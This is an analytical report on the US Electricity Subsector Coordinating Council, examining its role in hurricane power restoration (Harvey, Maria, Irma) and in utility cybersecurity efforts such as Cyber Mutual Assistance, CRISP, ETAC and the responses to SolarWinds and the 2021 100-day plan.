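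Harvey is hard to compare with the other hurricanes. It sat over Texas and Louisiana for days, and some places lost power more than once. DeAnn Walker, who chaired the Texas utility commission, testified at the House Energy and Commerce Committee hearing *The 2017 Hurricane Season* (2018) that flooded substations had caused most of the outages around Houston and Beaumont. Utilities brought in mobile substations or waited for the water to go down. She said they probably needed little mutual assistance there because visiting crews usually repair wind damage to poles and wires.

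The council has kept meeting during large storms since then. President Biden joined its call on October 11, 2024, after Hurricane Milton. According to the Edison Electric Institute (2024), it was the eighth call since Helene became a hurricane a little over two weeks earlier. The council also met repeatedly during Winter Storm Fern in January 2026. Four days after that storm began, utilities had restored power to about 685,000 customers, according to the Edison Electric Institute (2026).

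The ESCC's list of public statements has statements on Hurricanes Helene and Milton but none on Ian in 2022 or Beryl in 2024. A missing statement does not mean the council was inactive, because the list also has none on Harvey or Irma, and the council held daily calls during both.

### What the executives did in 2017

Fanning's testimony is the fullest public account of what the council does during a hurricane. During the 2017 storms, the council held daily calls with the affected companies and government officials. Energy Secretary Rick Perry was on every call, and Elaine Duke, the acting Secretary of Homeland Security, often joined.

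According to Fanning, participants in the calls identified specialized equipment that companies needed and arranged for utility workers to get back into disaster areas. They also worked to lift temporary flight restrictions so that companies could inspect damaged lines with aircraft and drones, and they coordinated with the fuel, telecommunications, transportation and water industries.

Some of the help had nothing to do with electricity. Fanning told the committee that within 20 minutes of a phone call, Southern Company had sent pilots and drones to help find survivors in Houston. Its Alabama subsidiary sent machinery that could work in deep water. Fanning also said the council's founders meant it to focus on cyber and physical attacks, and that it took on storm response later.

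This testimony shows that the calls covered real problems. It does not give the dates when anyone raised a problem or officials solved it, so the time saved is unknown. Fanning said the calls were "essential," but he was a leader of the organization he was describing.

### Puerto Rico after Maria

Hurricane Maria crossed Puerto Rico on September 20, 2017, and all of the island's 1.57 million electricity customers lost power, according to EIA. The Puerto Rico Electric Power Authority (PREPA), the government-owned utility, was in a poor position to respond. It was about $9 billion in debt, had been in a process similar to bankruptcy since July, and had canceled its tree-trimming program to save money. Repairs after Irma, which had passed just north of the island two weeks earlier, had also used up much of PREPA's stock of materials.

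The council became involved quickly, holding a call on September 28 with Perry, senior Homeland Security official Chris Krebs and others. In the council's 2017 release *Electric Power Industry Closely Coordinating Across the Sector and With Its Federal*, Fanning said the call had helped lay "a strong foundation" for a long and complicated restoration. But mutual assistance normally begins with a request from the damaged utility, and PREPA did not make one until October 31.

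PREPA's director, Ricardo Ramos, offered several reasons:

- **Money.** He was unsure that PREPA could repay the mainland utilities, Utility Dive reported.
- **Logistics.** In Ramos (2017), in *Statement of Ricardo Ramos*, he told the Senate that he believed PREPA could not meet the requirements for mutual assistance, such as housing for the crews.
- **Communications.** PREPA lost contact with the American Public Power Association after the storm. Ramos said he would otherwise have called for mutual aid, according to E&E News' *Cash crunch slowed Puerto Rico's appeal for grid help, CEO says*.

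The first two reasons are more convincing than the third. PREPA's headquarters lacked reliable communications for several weeks, but the utility still hired a contractor. Sixteen days after the storm, the public power association confirmed that PREPA had decided not to ask for help, E&E News reported in *Puerto Rico utility says 'no thanks' to assistance*. About 1,100 companies were ready to help.

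The contractor was Whitefish Energy, a small Montana company. Ramos told the Senate that only two of about half a dozen proposals offered the immediate help PREPA needed. One company wanted a guaranteed payment of $25 million, while Whitefish was willing to charge only for completed work and for moving its crews and equipment in and out. That could appeal to a utility with very little cash. The contract, which members of Congress put at $300 million, caused an outcry, and Ramos canceled it in late October at the governor's urging.

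PREPA may not bear all of the blame. E&E News' *New 'day one' for Puerto Rico grid repair, 7 weeks after storm* reports one person's claim that a request for mutual aid would have gone ahead before Maria if FEMA had not intervened. The same person said that a PREPA official at a September 15 meeting had not pushed for quick action.

Chief executives and cabinet officials should have been able to resolve the worry about repayment together. On September 26 the President had authorized the federal government to cover the full cost of Puerto Rico's emergency work. But reimbursement comes after the work, and PREPA needed cash and housing for crews immediately. If the federal government had promised to pay the mainland utilities directly and planned housing for their workers, PREPA might have requested help sooner. It is unclear whether anyone on the council's calls proposed this.

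Instead, on September 30 FEMA put the Army Corps of Engineers in charge of the federal repair effort. The Corps had never led a large power restoration after a disaster in the United States. It had no contract in place for grid repair, and its purchasing process was slower than a private utility's. A legal challenge to one of its contracts then delayed the arrival of more line workers.

The trade associations answered PREPA's October 31 request the same day, but help was slow to arrive. Two industry representatives reached the island on November 3 to assess the damage and plan the work. On November 22, the governor put one of them in charge of coordinating the restoration. Management teams began arriving in December, and the industry sent additional crews and equipment in January. New York's utilities had sent a separate group under an agreement between state governors, without waiting for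 the industry's mutual assistance system.

On January 3, 2018, 58 percent of the customers able to receive power had it. The figure reached 95 percent on March 29, and full restoration took about 11 months.

An earlier request would probably have shortened Puerto Rico's blackout, but it would still have been very long. In the US Virgin Islands, Irma and Maria damaged more than 90 percent of the aboveground lines, and the utility was also in financial trouble. It received mutual assistance and had only about 55,000 customers, yet restoration took about five months. Ramos also pointed out that Puerto Rico needed about six months to recover from Hurricane Hugo in 1989, when PREPA had roughly 4,000 more employees and a grid in better condition.

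GAO identified four main factors that affected the federal effort in the two territories: the difficulty of moving crews and supplies to islands, shortages of materials, the utilities' finances and neglected equipment, and a federal role that nobody had planned for. Poor contact between executives and the government was not among them. In response, FEMA planned a permanent task force on power, and the Corps considered setting up repair contracts in advance.

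Members of Congress were harsher about PREPA. At the November 2017 hearing, Ramón-Luis Nieves, a former Puerto Rican senator, said that the mainland associations had offered help from the first day but PREPA had lacked the will to accept it. Fanning told the same committee that the council "was not asked to help" with mutual assistance. He had still called senior executives at AT&T and Verizon to coordinate repairs to the phone and power networks.

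The council's access to the Energy Secretary was therefore of limited use without a working utility to receive the help. A damaged mainland utility normally has staff to direct visiting crews, places to put them and enough credit to pay them. The council coordinates companies that already have these things, and it had no ready way to supply them to a utility that lacked them.

### Why Florida recovered faster from Irma

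Sandy is a poor baseline for measuring the council's effect because executives and officials were already working together during that storm. Senior Energy Department leaders began daily calls with chief executives the day before Sandy made landfall, and the Secretary also took part. Comparing Sandy with later storms therefore mostly compares an informal version of this coordination with a formal one.

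Wilma, in October 2005, is a better "before" case because it was about as strong as Irma when it reached Florida and came ashore at almost the same place as Irma's second landfall. According to EIA's *Hurricane Irma cut power to nearly two-thirds of Florida's electricity customers* (2017), utilities restored about 9 percent of the state's customers per day after Irma, compared with 4 percent after Wilma.

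That comparison makes the improvement look larger than it was. EIA measured restoration as a share of all customers in the state, and Irma had cut power to far more of them than Wilma had, which left more to restore. Of the customers who had lost power, utilities had restored about 72 percent five days after Irma's landfall and about 56 percent five days after Wilma's. This is still a clear improvement, but well short of a doubling.

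Florida Power & Light, the state's largest utility, improved more. It gave these figures to the state regulator, and they appear in the Florida Public Service Commission's *Review of Florida's Electric Utility Hurricane Preparedness and Restoration Actions 2018* (2018):

| Florida Power & Light | Wilma, 2005 | Irma, 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Customers who lost power | 3.2 million | 4.4 million |
| Time to restore half | 5 days | 1 day |
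| Time to restore all | 18 days | 10 days |
| Average time to restore | 5.4 days | 2.1 days |

The council was one of many changes between the two storms. After the hurricanes of 2004 and 2005, Florida's regulator ordered investor-owned utilities to inspect each wooden pole every eight years, trim trees more regularly and strengthen their high-voltage lines. These measures, known as hardening, prevent outages and make repairs easier. During Irma, 82 percent of Florida Power & Light's ordinary overhead feeders, the main lines of a local network, lost power, compared with 69 percent of hardened feeders and 18 percent of underground ones. Hardened feeders also took half as many hours of construction work to restore.

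The reduction in repair work is probably the biggest reason for the faster recovery, since crews that spend half as long on each line can move on to the next one sooner. The evidence is imperfect because utilities were too busy restoring power to collect all the data they were supposed to, so they reconstructed some of it afterward, and their methods differed. But the regulator found that hardened poles failed less often than other poles at each of the state's three largest investor-owned utilities.

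Smart meters and automated controls helped too. A utility with older equipment may have to rely on customers' calls and on crews driving along the lines to learn which neighborhoods have lost power. EIA credited newer technology with giving Florida's utilities faster and more accurate information about outages. When Congress asked about Irma, Patricia Hoffman, a senior Energy Department official, also cited this technology, along with mutual assistance and hardening. EIA's explanation, which Fanning quoted in his own testimony, does not mention the council.

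Many of Florida's utilities also asked for crews before Irma arrived, and every utility told the regulator that it had received all the assistance it requested. The utilities may begin planning as much as ten days before a hurricane makes landfall. Investor-owned companies get much of their help through seven regional mutual assistance groups.

The council may have helped speed up recovery. During Sandy, utilities across the region held on to their own crews until they knew where the storm would do the most damage, and many states did not understand how mutual assistance worked. Fanning said that the industry reorganized the regional groups after the storm, and that the council had improved cooperation among the three kinds of utilities. However, the industry could have reorganized its crew-sharing without a standing channel to the White House.

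Crews responding to Irma still ran into problems that had slowed crews after Sandy in 2012. Mass evacuations before Irma filled Florida's roads and emptied its gas stations, which delayed some workers. The state's regulator suggested that the legislature consider emergency procedures for traffic, fuel and lodging for visiting crews. The Energy Secretary spoke with utility executives by phone every day at the time, but this direct contact did not prevent a fuel problem already known from Sandy.

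### Where executives could make a difference

The council is most likely to have saved time on obstacles that require a decision from a senior federal official, such as flight restrictions. A utility cannot fly a drone in closed airspace, no matter how many crews it has, and managers can use a quick aerial survey to decide where to send those crews first.

The federal government also has its own workers and equipment. During Sandy, three federal agencies that sell power from government dams sent 235 people and about 200 pieces of equipment to help restore lines and substations. Two of them had never joined this kind of federal response alongside investor-owned utilities. A local storm manager would have struggled to arrange such help.

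During Sandy, officials also gave utility trucks emergency-responder status, which let them go to the front of fuel lines. The Department of Energy concluded that direct contact between chief executives and federal leaders had helped restore power. But it found that some companies did not know how to request a waiver of state or federal rules, or that an agency had already granted one. Regular calls are an easy way to give companies this information.

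Most of these examples come from Sandy, which struck before the council took its present form. A permanent council might make the same help more reliable by giving new officials and executives a routine to follow. That benefit would be largest in a storm that got less attention from the President, and it would be hard to see in statewide restoration figures.

How much the council helps probably also depends on the stage of the recovery. Florida Power & Light restored power to half of its customers within a day of Irma. That was probably too soon for most requests to Washington to have mattered, except those that executives made before landfall. In the hardest-hit parts of the Panhandle after Michael, rebuilding poles and wires took the most time. The council probably helps most between those stages, when crews are available but cannot reach or locate the damage.

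### Who has checked

Most of the praise for the council's storm work comes from people who took part in it. Its April 2026 brochure says that industry and government now "work seamlessly together" in disasters, but gives no restoration times to support this. The council has praised the government in turn, publicly thanking President Trump in February 2018 for extending full federal funding of Puerto Rico's restoration, according to Daily Energy Insider. A railroad security network, from outside the electricity industry, praised the council and the utilities for sharing information, but its praise appears in the Edison Electric Institute's *From Sandy to Today Lessons Learned*.

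The Florida regulator's review is more independent, and it draws on detailed data from a storm in which the council was very active. In its key findings, the regulator credits the state's hardening programs and reports that outages were much shorter than in 2004 and 2005, but it does not mention the council. The regulator had reason to emphasize hardening, since it had ordered the work and allowed utilities to charge customers for it. It was also reviewing what happened inside Florida, so it might not have noticed actions taken in Washington, such as lifting a flight restriction.

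A later GAO review of disasters between 2017 and 2021 comes closer to answering the question. It reported that responses were more effective when federal, industry and local organizations had strong working relationships. This fits the council's purpose, and Puerto Rico is a good example of weak relationships and a less effective response. But GAO was summarizing lessons from officials and agency reports, and its finding applies to good relationships with a governor or a county emergency office as much as to a chief executive's call to a cabinet secretary. GAO's *Electricity Grid*, a 2021 report on hurricane resilience, lists improvements since 2012 that include hardening, new technology and mutual aid programs, all of which would speed up recovery with or without the council.

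A better test would use the records of the calls. If the council and the Energy Department published the date of each request, the date an agency acted on it, and the number of customers waiting on it, outsiders could compare the delays with those in earlier storms. They could also see which requests were already moving through the ordinary emergency channels when a chief executive raised them.

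## How does Cyber Mutual Assistance work, and has it been used?

Cyber Mutual Assistance, which the ESCC set up in 2016, lets utilities borrow cybersecurity experts, services and equipment from one another. Participants can also exchange warnings and attend briefings through the program, and this may be most of what they do. No public account appears to describe a utility lending staff or equipment through it. But the program's confidentiality rules would hide most such loans, so the lack of a record is only weak evidence that there haven't been any.

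### The attack on Ukraine

In slides from about 2018, Batz, a security director at the Edison Electric Institute, lists two events that came before the program: the grid-attack exercise GridEx III in November 2015 and a real attack on Ukraine's grid the following month.

On December 23, 2015, attackers cut power to about 225,000 customers of three regional electricity companies in Ukraine. They had entered the companies' office networks months earlier through infected email attachments, then stolen the passwords that employees used to reach the control systems remotely. On the day of the attack, they used the companies' own controls to open circuit breakers at dozens of substations. They also wiped computers, disabled the devices that linked substations to control rooms, and flooded a call center with fake calls.

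Employees restored power within about six hours by driving to the substations and closing the breakers by hand. Restoring the computers took much longer, and the control centers were still not working normally months later. American utilities had decades of practice sending each other line crews, but no organized way to lend people who could rebuild a control room's computers.

*Cyber Mutual Assistance Workshop Report* (Monken, Maymi et al., 2018) reports that in March 2016, the regional groups that arrange storm aid had legal and financial terms for sharing bucket trucks, line workers, and parts such as poles and wires, but none for cyber help. The Army Cyber Institute had invited utilities, NERC, U.S. Cyber Command and others to West Point to discuss what a similar arrangement for cyberattacks would need. Participants asked who would lead the response if attackers hit a utility that supplied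 a military base, and whether the base would get help before private customers. They also worried about antitrust law and rules requiring companies to report breaches.

Less than eleven weeks after the Ukraine attack, an Edison Electric Institute official spoke at the workshop about a working group on cyber mutual assistance. The program's confidentiality agreement is dated June 15, 2016. Testifying for the industry in February 2017, Aaronson (2017) told a House committee that companies had to plan their recovery as well as defend the grid.

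### Joining

The program was at first open only to organizations that provide electricity or materially support its supply, according to the Electricity Subsector Coordinating Council's April 2017 guide, *The ESCC's Cyber Mutual Assistance Program*. It later admitted natural gas companies. Joining is free, and each participant has to do two things.

A company must first name a coordinator as its single point of contact for the program. The coordinator must be a senior employee with the authority to act for the company, and must have or manage enough technical expertise to understand a complicated request. A technician who had to find a vice president before offering help could lose a day. The same concern about authority led NIAC to ask for chief executives in 2010.

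The participant must also sign a mutual non-disclosure agreement. The American Public Power Association's *Public Power Cyber Incident Response Playbook*, a guide for small and medium-sized utilities, includes the June 2016 text. The agreement covers nearly everything participants learn through the program, including what a visitor sees on a computer screen. Participants may use the information only for the program, except that a company may use it internally to deal with an actual or threatened cyber emergency of its own. A utility that helps a neighbor can therefore search its own network for the same attacker, which gives it a self-interested reason to volunteer.

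Any participant can leave on ten days' notice, but the confidentiality terms last another ten years. Every participant must agree in writing to any change to the agreement. That was presumably manageable in 2016, but it would be very difficult with more than 190 participants, unless a later version has relaxed the rule.

### Asking for help and paying for it

A utility can request help from one, several, or all of the other participants, either during an attack or before one it expects. A small utility can have a larger utility or a joint action agency (an organization through which municipal utilities pool services) pass on its requests. This proxy also signs the confidentiality agreement but cannot commit the utility to anything.

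Participants in Cyber Mutual Assistance don't have to respond to a request for help. Those that do can offer people, services or equipment. The help is meant to be advisory and short-term, and much of it can take place by video call. A utility that receives emergency help reimburses the responders' expenses, as it would after a storm.

The published agreement has no terms for accidents, so it doesn't settle who pays for the damage if a visiting engineer gives an instruction that shuts down a control system. It does state that information shared under the program carries no warranty and that recipients are not entitled to rely on its accuracy. This would probably give a helper some protection against a claim over bad advice. The American Public Power Association recommends reviewing "legal agreements" before an incident, so participants may have separate liability terms that are not public.

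Federal law protects companies from some lawsuits when they share technical signs of an attack with each other or with the government. Geller (2026) reported in *Electric utilities join industries urging renewal of cybersecurity information-sharing law* that this law was due to expire in December 2026. Because the law is about sharing information, it may not help a company whose employee damages someone else's equipment, even if Congress renews it.

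Between emergencies, participants get playbooks and software tools and can train together at two in-person meetings a year. Program staff hold briefings on new threats and geopolitical events. An executive committee oversees the program. Around 2018 it had seven members, including one from a regional grid operator. The council itself no longer reserves a seat for grid operators, but they still took part in the program in 2021.

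### Who has joined

According to Batz, the program had 146 participants around 2018, serving about 80 percent of US electricity customers and 75 percent of gas customers. The Electricity Subsector Coordinating Council reports that by April 2026 it had more than 190, serving more than 85 percent of each group. Participation grew by about 30 percent, but the share of electricity customers served rose by only about five points, probably because most of the largest companies joined early.

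The program covers a much smaller share of utilities than of customers. Even if every participant were a public power utility or cooperative, fewer than one in ten of the country's roughly 2,900 such utilities would be in the program. By comparison, more than 2,000 of them have signed the national agreement on storm aid.

Small utilities have the most to gain from the program because they often rely on two to five IT staff and managers to respond to cyber attacks, while a large company may employ dozens of people for this. The program has no minimum size requirement, and NRECA, the cooperatives' association, tells its members that any of them can join. A small utility may still lack a senior employee with the technical skills to serve as coordinator. Some of the utilities missing from the count may get help through a joint action agency, but there is no public figure for how many.

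### An invented example

Suppose a town's electric utility has 9,000 customers and two IT employees. It joined the program three years ago, and its joint action agency handles requests on its behalf.

On Monday morning a clerk at a utility finds the billing records locked and a ransom note on the screen, though the power is still on. The IT manager isolates the infected computers but leaves them running, because shutting them down would erase temporary memory that investigators need. She calls the general manager and the utility's lawyer, insurer and contracted cybersecurity firm. She also reports the attack to the FBI and the E-ISAC. The cybersecurity firm starts work remotely but cannot send anyone until Thursday.

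By noon the general manager worries that the attackers could move from the office network into the system that controls the substations. The agency sends a request to every coordinator in the program. The utility needs someone who has rebuilt its type of login server after a ransomware attack, an engineer who knows its control software, and some clean laptops. Most coordinators decline or don't reply, and several are busy checking their own networks. A large investor-owned company offers two specialists by video, and a cooperative ninety miles away offers an engineer and six laptops. The parties agree in writing on dates and expenses.

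The specialists spend Tuesday watching the IT manager's shared screen. They tell her which logs to save and warn her not to restore anything until she has checked that the backups are clean. She does all the typing, and the lawyer and the hired firm remain in charge of the investigation. The specialists' colleagues at the large company search its systems for traces of the same attackers.

The cooperative's engineer arrives on Wednesday and finds a forgotten connection between the office network and the substation controls. On his advice, the utility disconnects it and sends employees to the substations in case they have to operate them by hand. The hired firm's team takes over on Thursday. By the following Tuesday the utility can send bills again, and the engineer goes home. The cooperative sends an invoice for his wages, his travel and the use of the laptops. The hired firm stays for another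 three months.

In this example, the borrowed experts share their experience during the first few days but do little of the rebuilding, which is likely what "advisory and short-term" means in practice. A storm crew, by contrast, may set poles for weeks.

Small utilities have other sources of help, although these are changing. In September 2026, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency dropped six free assessments for infrastructure operators, which an industry representative blamed on severe budget cuts (Geller, 2026, *CISA scraps 6 free cybersecurity assessments for critical infrastructure operators*). The next month, Accenture, the security company Dragos and the SANS Institute announced a $10 million program of free tools and training for up to 500 small utilities (Greig, 2026, *Tech trio launches $10 million initiative to help under-resourced utilities bolster cybersecurity*).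 The assessments and the program would mostly help a utility prepare for an attack, and neither replaces talking to an experienced colleague during one.

### Why cyber aid is harder than storm aid

Utilities outside a hurricane's path can usually spare crews, but a cyber attack can reach companies thousands of miles apart at once, especially if they use the same software. Batz says a utility that might lend help worries, "Am I next? Am I ready to respond?"

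The program's biggest weakness is that participants have the strongest reason to keep their experts at home during a widespread attack, when borrowed experts would be far more valuable. In 2017 the council described the program's purpose as "surge capacity" for an incident that exceeds what one company can handle. A utility attacked alone can probably hire a specialist firm, but if attackers hit thirty utilities, those firms may run out of people. The program is better suited to incidents between these extremes, such as an attack on a few utilities that the rest can soon rule out on their own networks.

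Skills also transfer less easily. A line worker from Ohio can quickly learn how a Florida utility builds its lines, but control systems vary in make, age and setup. Participants in the West Point workshop named 52 skills that cyber aid might require. Thirty fitted the government's standard list of cybersecurity work. Ten involved control systems and the physical grid, such as analyzing the high-voltage network. The other twelve included leading a mixed team and helping office IT staff and control engineers understand each other. Very few people have all of these skills, so a utility has to request specific ones, even though it may not yet know what is wrong.

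Old equipment makes this worse. Monken and colleagues cite an estimate that only 10 to 20 percent of companies installed the security updates their control-system suppliers released. Updating an office computer might interrupt email, but updating a substation's controls could cause a power cut, so a visitor who follows good office practice could do real damage.

Trust is also a problem, because a cyber expert may have to see a utility's passwords, network maps and security flaws, while storm crews work on poles beside a public road. The workshop's organizers listed background checks and security clearances among the issues to settle. Limiting helpers to advice avoids some of this problem, because the utility's own employees can keep control of its systems, but it also means that the program provides little extra labor.

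Lending equipment can require a regulator's permission, since customers have paid for a utility's property through their bills. In February 2021, several New York utilities asked the state's Public Service Commission to approve in advance any transfers or leases to other participants in the program. The commission agreed on July 15. Its decision lets the state's largest electric and gas utilities share assets with participants elsewhere in the United States and Canada (Paul, *New York clears gas, electric utilities to share assets during cyberattacks*, 2021). They may do so before, during or after an attack (Work Truck, *New York Utilities Unite Against Cyber-Attacks*, 2021). The utilities don't have to request, accept or provide help.

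The New York commission gave advance approval soon after the ransomware attack on Colonial Pipeline disrupted fuel supplies along the East Coast, when the Cyber Mutual Assistance program was five years old. Without that approval, a New York company that wanted to send a server to a utility under attack might have had to wait for the commission's permission. Utilities in other states may still face that delay, depending on their states' rules.

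### What is known about its use

Public descriptions of the program focus on information sharing. The American Public Power Association's *What Is Cyber Mutual Assistance?*, a summary from the program's tenth year, explains that participants can get alerts from one another, attend briefings, and request help after an attack or to strengthen their defenses beforehand. It doesn't give the number of requests or describe any of them. The association's older response guide states that participants also use the program when industry or government identifies a serious threat or software flaw, but it gives no specific examples.

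Requests for information are plausibly much more common than requests for staff. Asking 190 coordinators whether they have seen a suspicious file takes little effort, and the answer may protect all of them. A utility that borrows an engineer has to admit to an attack, give an outsider access and pay for the help. The program has not published figures comparing the two kinds of request.

The 2025 attack on Nova Scotia Power, whose chief executive sits on the council, shows how hard it is to find out whether Cyber Mutual Assistance has been used. Criminals broke into the company's systems on March 19, but it did not notice until April 25. It later confirmed that this was a ransomware attack and that it had not paid the ransom. No customers lost power, but the attackers stole personal information, and the company notified about 375,000 people.

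In its report to the regulator, Nova Scotia Power (2025) attributed its response mainly to preparation, including repeated exercises and outside experts it had retained in advance. It hired the security firm Mandiant through a law firm and notified NERC and the E-ISAC. The public version of the report does not appear to mention Cyber Mutual Assistance, but the company redacted much of the section on its response, so the omission is weak evidence that it did not use the program.

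If the company did not use the program, that may be because it already had specialists on call under contract. Utilities also tend to have lawyers direct these investigations, partly because they expect lawsuits, and the lawyers may not want another company's employees involved.

It also needed a different type of help. The attack cut the link between customers' meters and the billing system. The company began hiring and training 100 people to read meters in person, and it did not restore the connections until March 2026, according to Nova Scotia Power's *Timeline of Cyber Incident* (2026). A few borrowed experts could have helped in the first week but would not have met a need that lasted eleven months.

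The public knows this much because a regulator demanded a report. In April 2026 the Nova Scotia Energy Board ordered the company to restore details it had blacked out, after the same details became public in a letter to Canada's privacy commissioner. Cyber Mutual Assistance has no such regulator, and participants do not have to disclose when they use it.

The Cyber Mutual Assistance confidentiality agreement covers requests for help and any list or compilation of information from participants, as well as passwords and network maps. Under the 2016 text, publishing even a yearly count of requests might require permission from every company counted. Some of this secrecy is justified, since attackers would like to know which utilities are short of staff, and companies might not ask for help if they expected news coverage of the request. But a total without names would reveal very little to an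 attacker, and the participants could agree to publish one.

A utility that received help can describe the experience publicly, as long as it leaves out what its helpers told it in confidence. Information may also be available through public records laws, which apply to many city-owned utilities. Under the agreement, a utility that gets a records request must notify the participants whose information was requested and release only what its lawyer concludes the law requires. Many states exempt details of infrastructure security, so a request might produce little beyond records such as an invoice for an engineer's travel.

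## What has the council contributed against cyber threats?

The Electricity Subsector Coordinating Council has probably helped most by getting chief executives to pay for network monitoring and to share the results with the government. In 2021 it worked with the Department of Energy on a campaign in which at least 150 utilities installed, or promised to install, equipment to detect intruders in their control systems. In other cyber episodes, analysts and regulators did most of the documented work. Nobody has traced a blackout in North America to a cyber attack, but the council is only one of several possible reasons for that.

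### What chief executives add

Security staff at utilities can warn each other without involving chief executives. According to *Testimony of Michael Ball* (2025), the E-ISAC keeps analysts on watch around the clock and shares threat information with more than 1,900 member and partner organizations. Executives are unlikely to spot anything those analysts missed, but they can approve funding, tell a whole company to treat a warning as urgent, and ask a cabinet official why useful information is still secret.

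Sharla Artz, an Xcel Energy vice president, told a House subcommittee in December 2025 that senior executives bring "resources and accountability" that have led industry and government to work together quickly (Artz, 2025, *Testimony of Sharla B. Artz*). Xcel's chief executive sits on the council, so Artz was not a neutral judge, but her argument is plausible.

The council says it formed a committee in 2015 to advise the industry's E-ISAC on analyzing and delivering warnings faster. After the attack on Ukraine's grid that December, it asked experts to plan how to run a damaged American grid, for instance by operating equipment by hand or deliberately splitting the network into parts. It wanted companies to practice these measures in advance.

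Secrecy is a harder problem, because the employee who has to find the intruder may lack the security clearance that the chief executive has.

The Department of Energy's *Observations, Insights, and Lessons Learned from Cohort 2021* describes how classified information sharing worked for security managers at energy companies who took part in a year-long federal fellowship. Managers without security clearances waited a long time to get them. Agencies then often lacked the staff or rooms for classified briefings, or argued that an unclassified discussion would be almost as useful. The managers also found classified information difficult to act on and wanted "tear lines," unclassified summaries that they could take back to work. Still, hearing the classified evidence gave them more confidence in the public warnings.

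That confidence may be the main benefit of briefing a chief executive, who can then approve an expensive search without revealing the classified information that prompted it. Executives can also press agencies to release a version of the warning that their staff can use. There is no public count of warnings that agencies declassified at the council's request.

A more basic complaint was that when the managers asked each agency whom to call first in an attack, each recommended itself. Several agencies would then ask for the same information. The managers also repeatedly received the same warnings, repackaged, from sources that included coordinating councils. By then the council had been the industry's official liaison to the government for eight years, but it had evidently not solved this problem for the people handling attacks.

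### How CRISP works

The Cybersecurity Risk Information Sharing Program (CRISP) lets a national laboratory look for attackers across many utilities at once. The E-ISAC manages it with the Department of Energy. Data moves through the program like this:

1. A utility installs a sensor at the outer edge of its network.
2. The sensor encrypts data about the traffic and sends it to Pacific Northwest National Laboratory. In the program's early days, Argonne National Laboratory received data as well.
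3. Laboratory analysts look for hostile activity, using government intelligence as well as the utilities' data.
4. They send alerts and defensive tools back to utilities without identifying the company that supplied the data.
5. The E-ISAC posts some of the findings on its secure website, so utilities outside the program can search for the same attacker.

A single utility might dismiss an unusual network connection as harmless, but an analyst who sees it at several utilities, or recognizes it from classified intelligence, has a better chance of understanding it.

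Companies that serve more than 90 percent of US customers take part in the program, but its fee is harder for small utilities to afford. The program once cost $8 million a year, paid mostly by utilities, according to E&E News' *DOE seeks to offer cyberthreat-sharing defenses to small utilities*. A separate federal effort to bring in smaller companies has cost about $3 million a year.

Another technical limit of CRISP is that it covers activity in participants' IT networks (E-ISAC, 2026), which are separate from the control systems that operate substations and power plants. Monitoring IT networks is useful because attackers often enter there and then move toward the control systems, but the sensors could miss someone who got into those systems another way. The Department of Energy has announced a pilot that would add control-system data.

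The council lists CRISP among its information-sharing efforts, although the Department of Energy and the industry pay for it and the E-ISAC runs it. The executives probably contributed by accepting the cost and the discomfort of sending their companies' network data to a federal laboratory, which a security manager would have had trouble approving alone.

### The Energy Threat Analysis Center

CRISP mostly shares data, while the Energy Threat Analysis Center (ETAC) brings analysts together. Congress authorized the program behind ETAC in the 2021 infrastructure law, according to Hill Heat's *Electric Grid, Pipeline, and LNG Facility Security, Resilience, and Emergency Response* (2026). At a national laboratory in Colorado, government analysts who know about the attackers work beside energy company analysts who know what a given weakness could do to a real power system. They work in both classified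 and unclassified settings.

The center has grown from four utility partners to 17 companies, including oil and gas firms, according to the *Statement of Scott I. Aaronson* (2026). The center shares its advice with the rest of the industry through the information-sharing centers.

The council's best-documented work concerns Salt Typhoon, a Chinese group that broke into major US telephone companies. The break-ins became public in late 2024, and ETAC issued four memos with specific advice for energy companies months later, between March and August 2025. Artz told Congress that the memos drew more than 1,000 views on the E-ISAC's website. That is modest for a service with 1,900 member and partner organizations, and the view count does not measure how many readers acted on the advice.

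Executives on the council probably helped by assigning staff to ETAC, but Artz described the council and ETAC as separate partnerships. Industry witnesses asked Congress to give ETAC a firmer legal basis. The House passed a bill to do so on June 29, 2026 (House Committee on Energy and Commerce, *House Passes Energy and Commerce Legislation to Strengthen Grid and Cyber Security*, 2026). The bill would extend ETAC's authorization through 2031 and went next to the Senate (Office of Congressman Gabe Evans, 2026).

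### SolarWinds, 2020

In December 2020, investigators discovered that suspected Russian hackers had hidden malicious code in an update to Orion, a network management program made by SolarWinds. Up to 18,000 customers had downloaded the update. Many large electric utilities used Orion, some of them inside their control networks.

The council held a call for utility executives the day after news of the SolarWinds breach broke, CyberScoop reported in *SolarWinds breach has industrial firms checking their networks for vulnerabilities*. It also issued a public statement that day. The Department of Energy wrote in *DOE Update on Cyber Incident Related to Solar Winds Compromise* that it was "in constant communication" with the leaders of the energy industry's coordinating councils.

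This fast response gave executives a reason to order searches of their own networks. Vasquez (2020) reports in *Huge federal hack ripples across energy industry* that Pacific Gas & Electric checked its systems even though it had no SolarWinds products on its company networks. But the company did not attribute that decision to the council's call, and the news alone might have prompted it.

Most of the remaining work was technical. The hackers had been active since at least March, so utilities had to remove the infected software and also look for other ways in that the attackers might have left behind. An Accenture executive said the search could take months. Patrick Miller, a former auditor for NERC, told Vasquez that some companies had neither the people nor the tools for it.

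CyberScoop's *Grid regulator warns utilities of risk of SolarWinds backdoor* reported that NERC sent utilities a questionnaire about their exposure and asked for any forensic data they had. This was probably a better way to find out how far the problem had spread than a conference call, which reaches executives before they know the answer.

### The 100-day plan, 2021

The Biden administration launched a 100-day plan for the electricity industry on April 20, 2021. The administration wanted utilities to install equipment that monitors industrial control systems, the computers that operate physical machinery. Many companies had concentrated on keeping attackers out and had little ability to detect those already inside.

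The Department of Energy led the plan in coordination with the council and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). By August, at least 150 utilities serving almost 90 million customers had "adopted or committed to adopting" such technology, according to the department's *Progress Report* (2021).

The government's count of companies that decided to buy equipment is the best public evidence that the council has affected cybersecurity, because chief executives can make that decision. However, the count does not separate working equipment from promised equipment, and it covers only about one in twenty US utilities, although these include many of the largest.

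The White House deserves much of the credit. Utility Dive reported that Kuhn, of the Edison Electric Institute, said the White House was "leading the effort" and called the plan complementary to the council's own work. The security managers in the federal fellowship said the administration's attention had made their companies' leaders focus more on control systems. They also thought the "100-day" label was misleading, because it suggested that most of the risk would be gone after 100 days.

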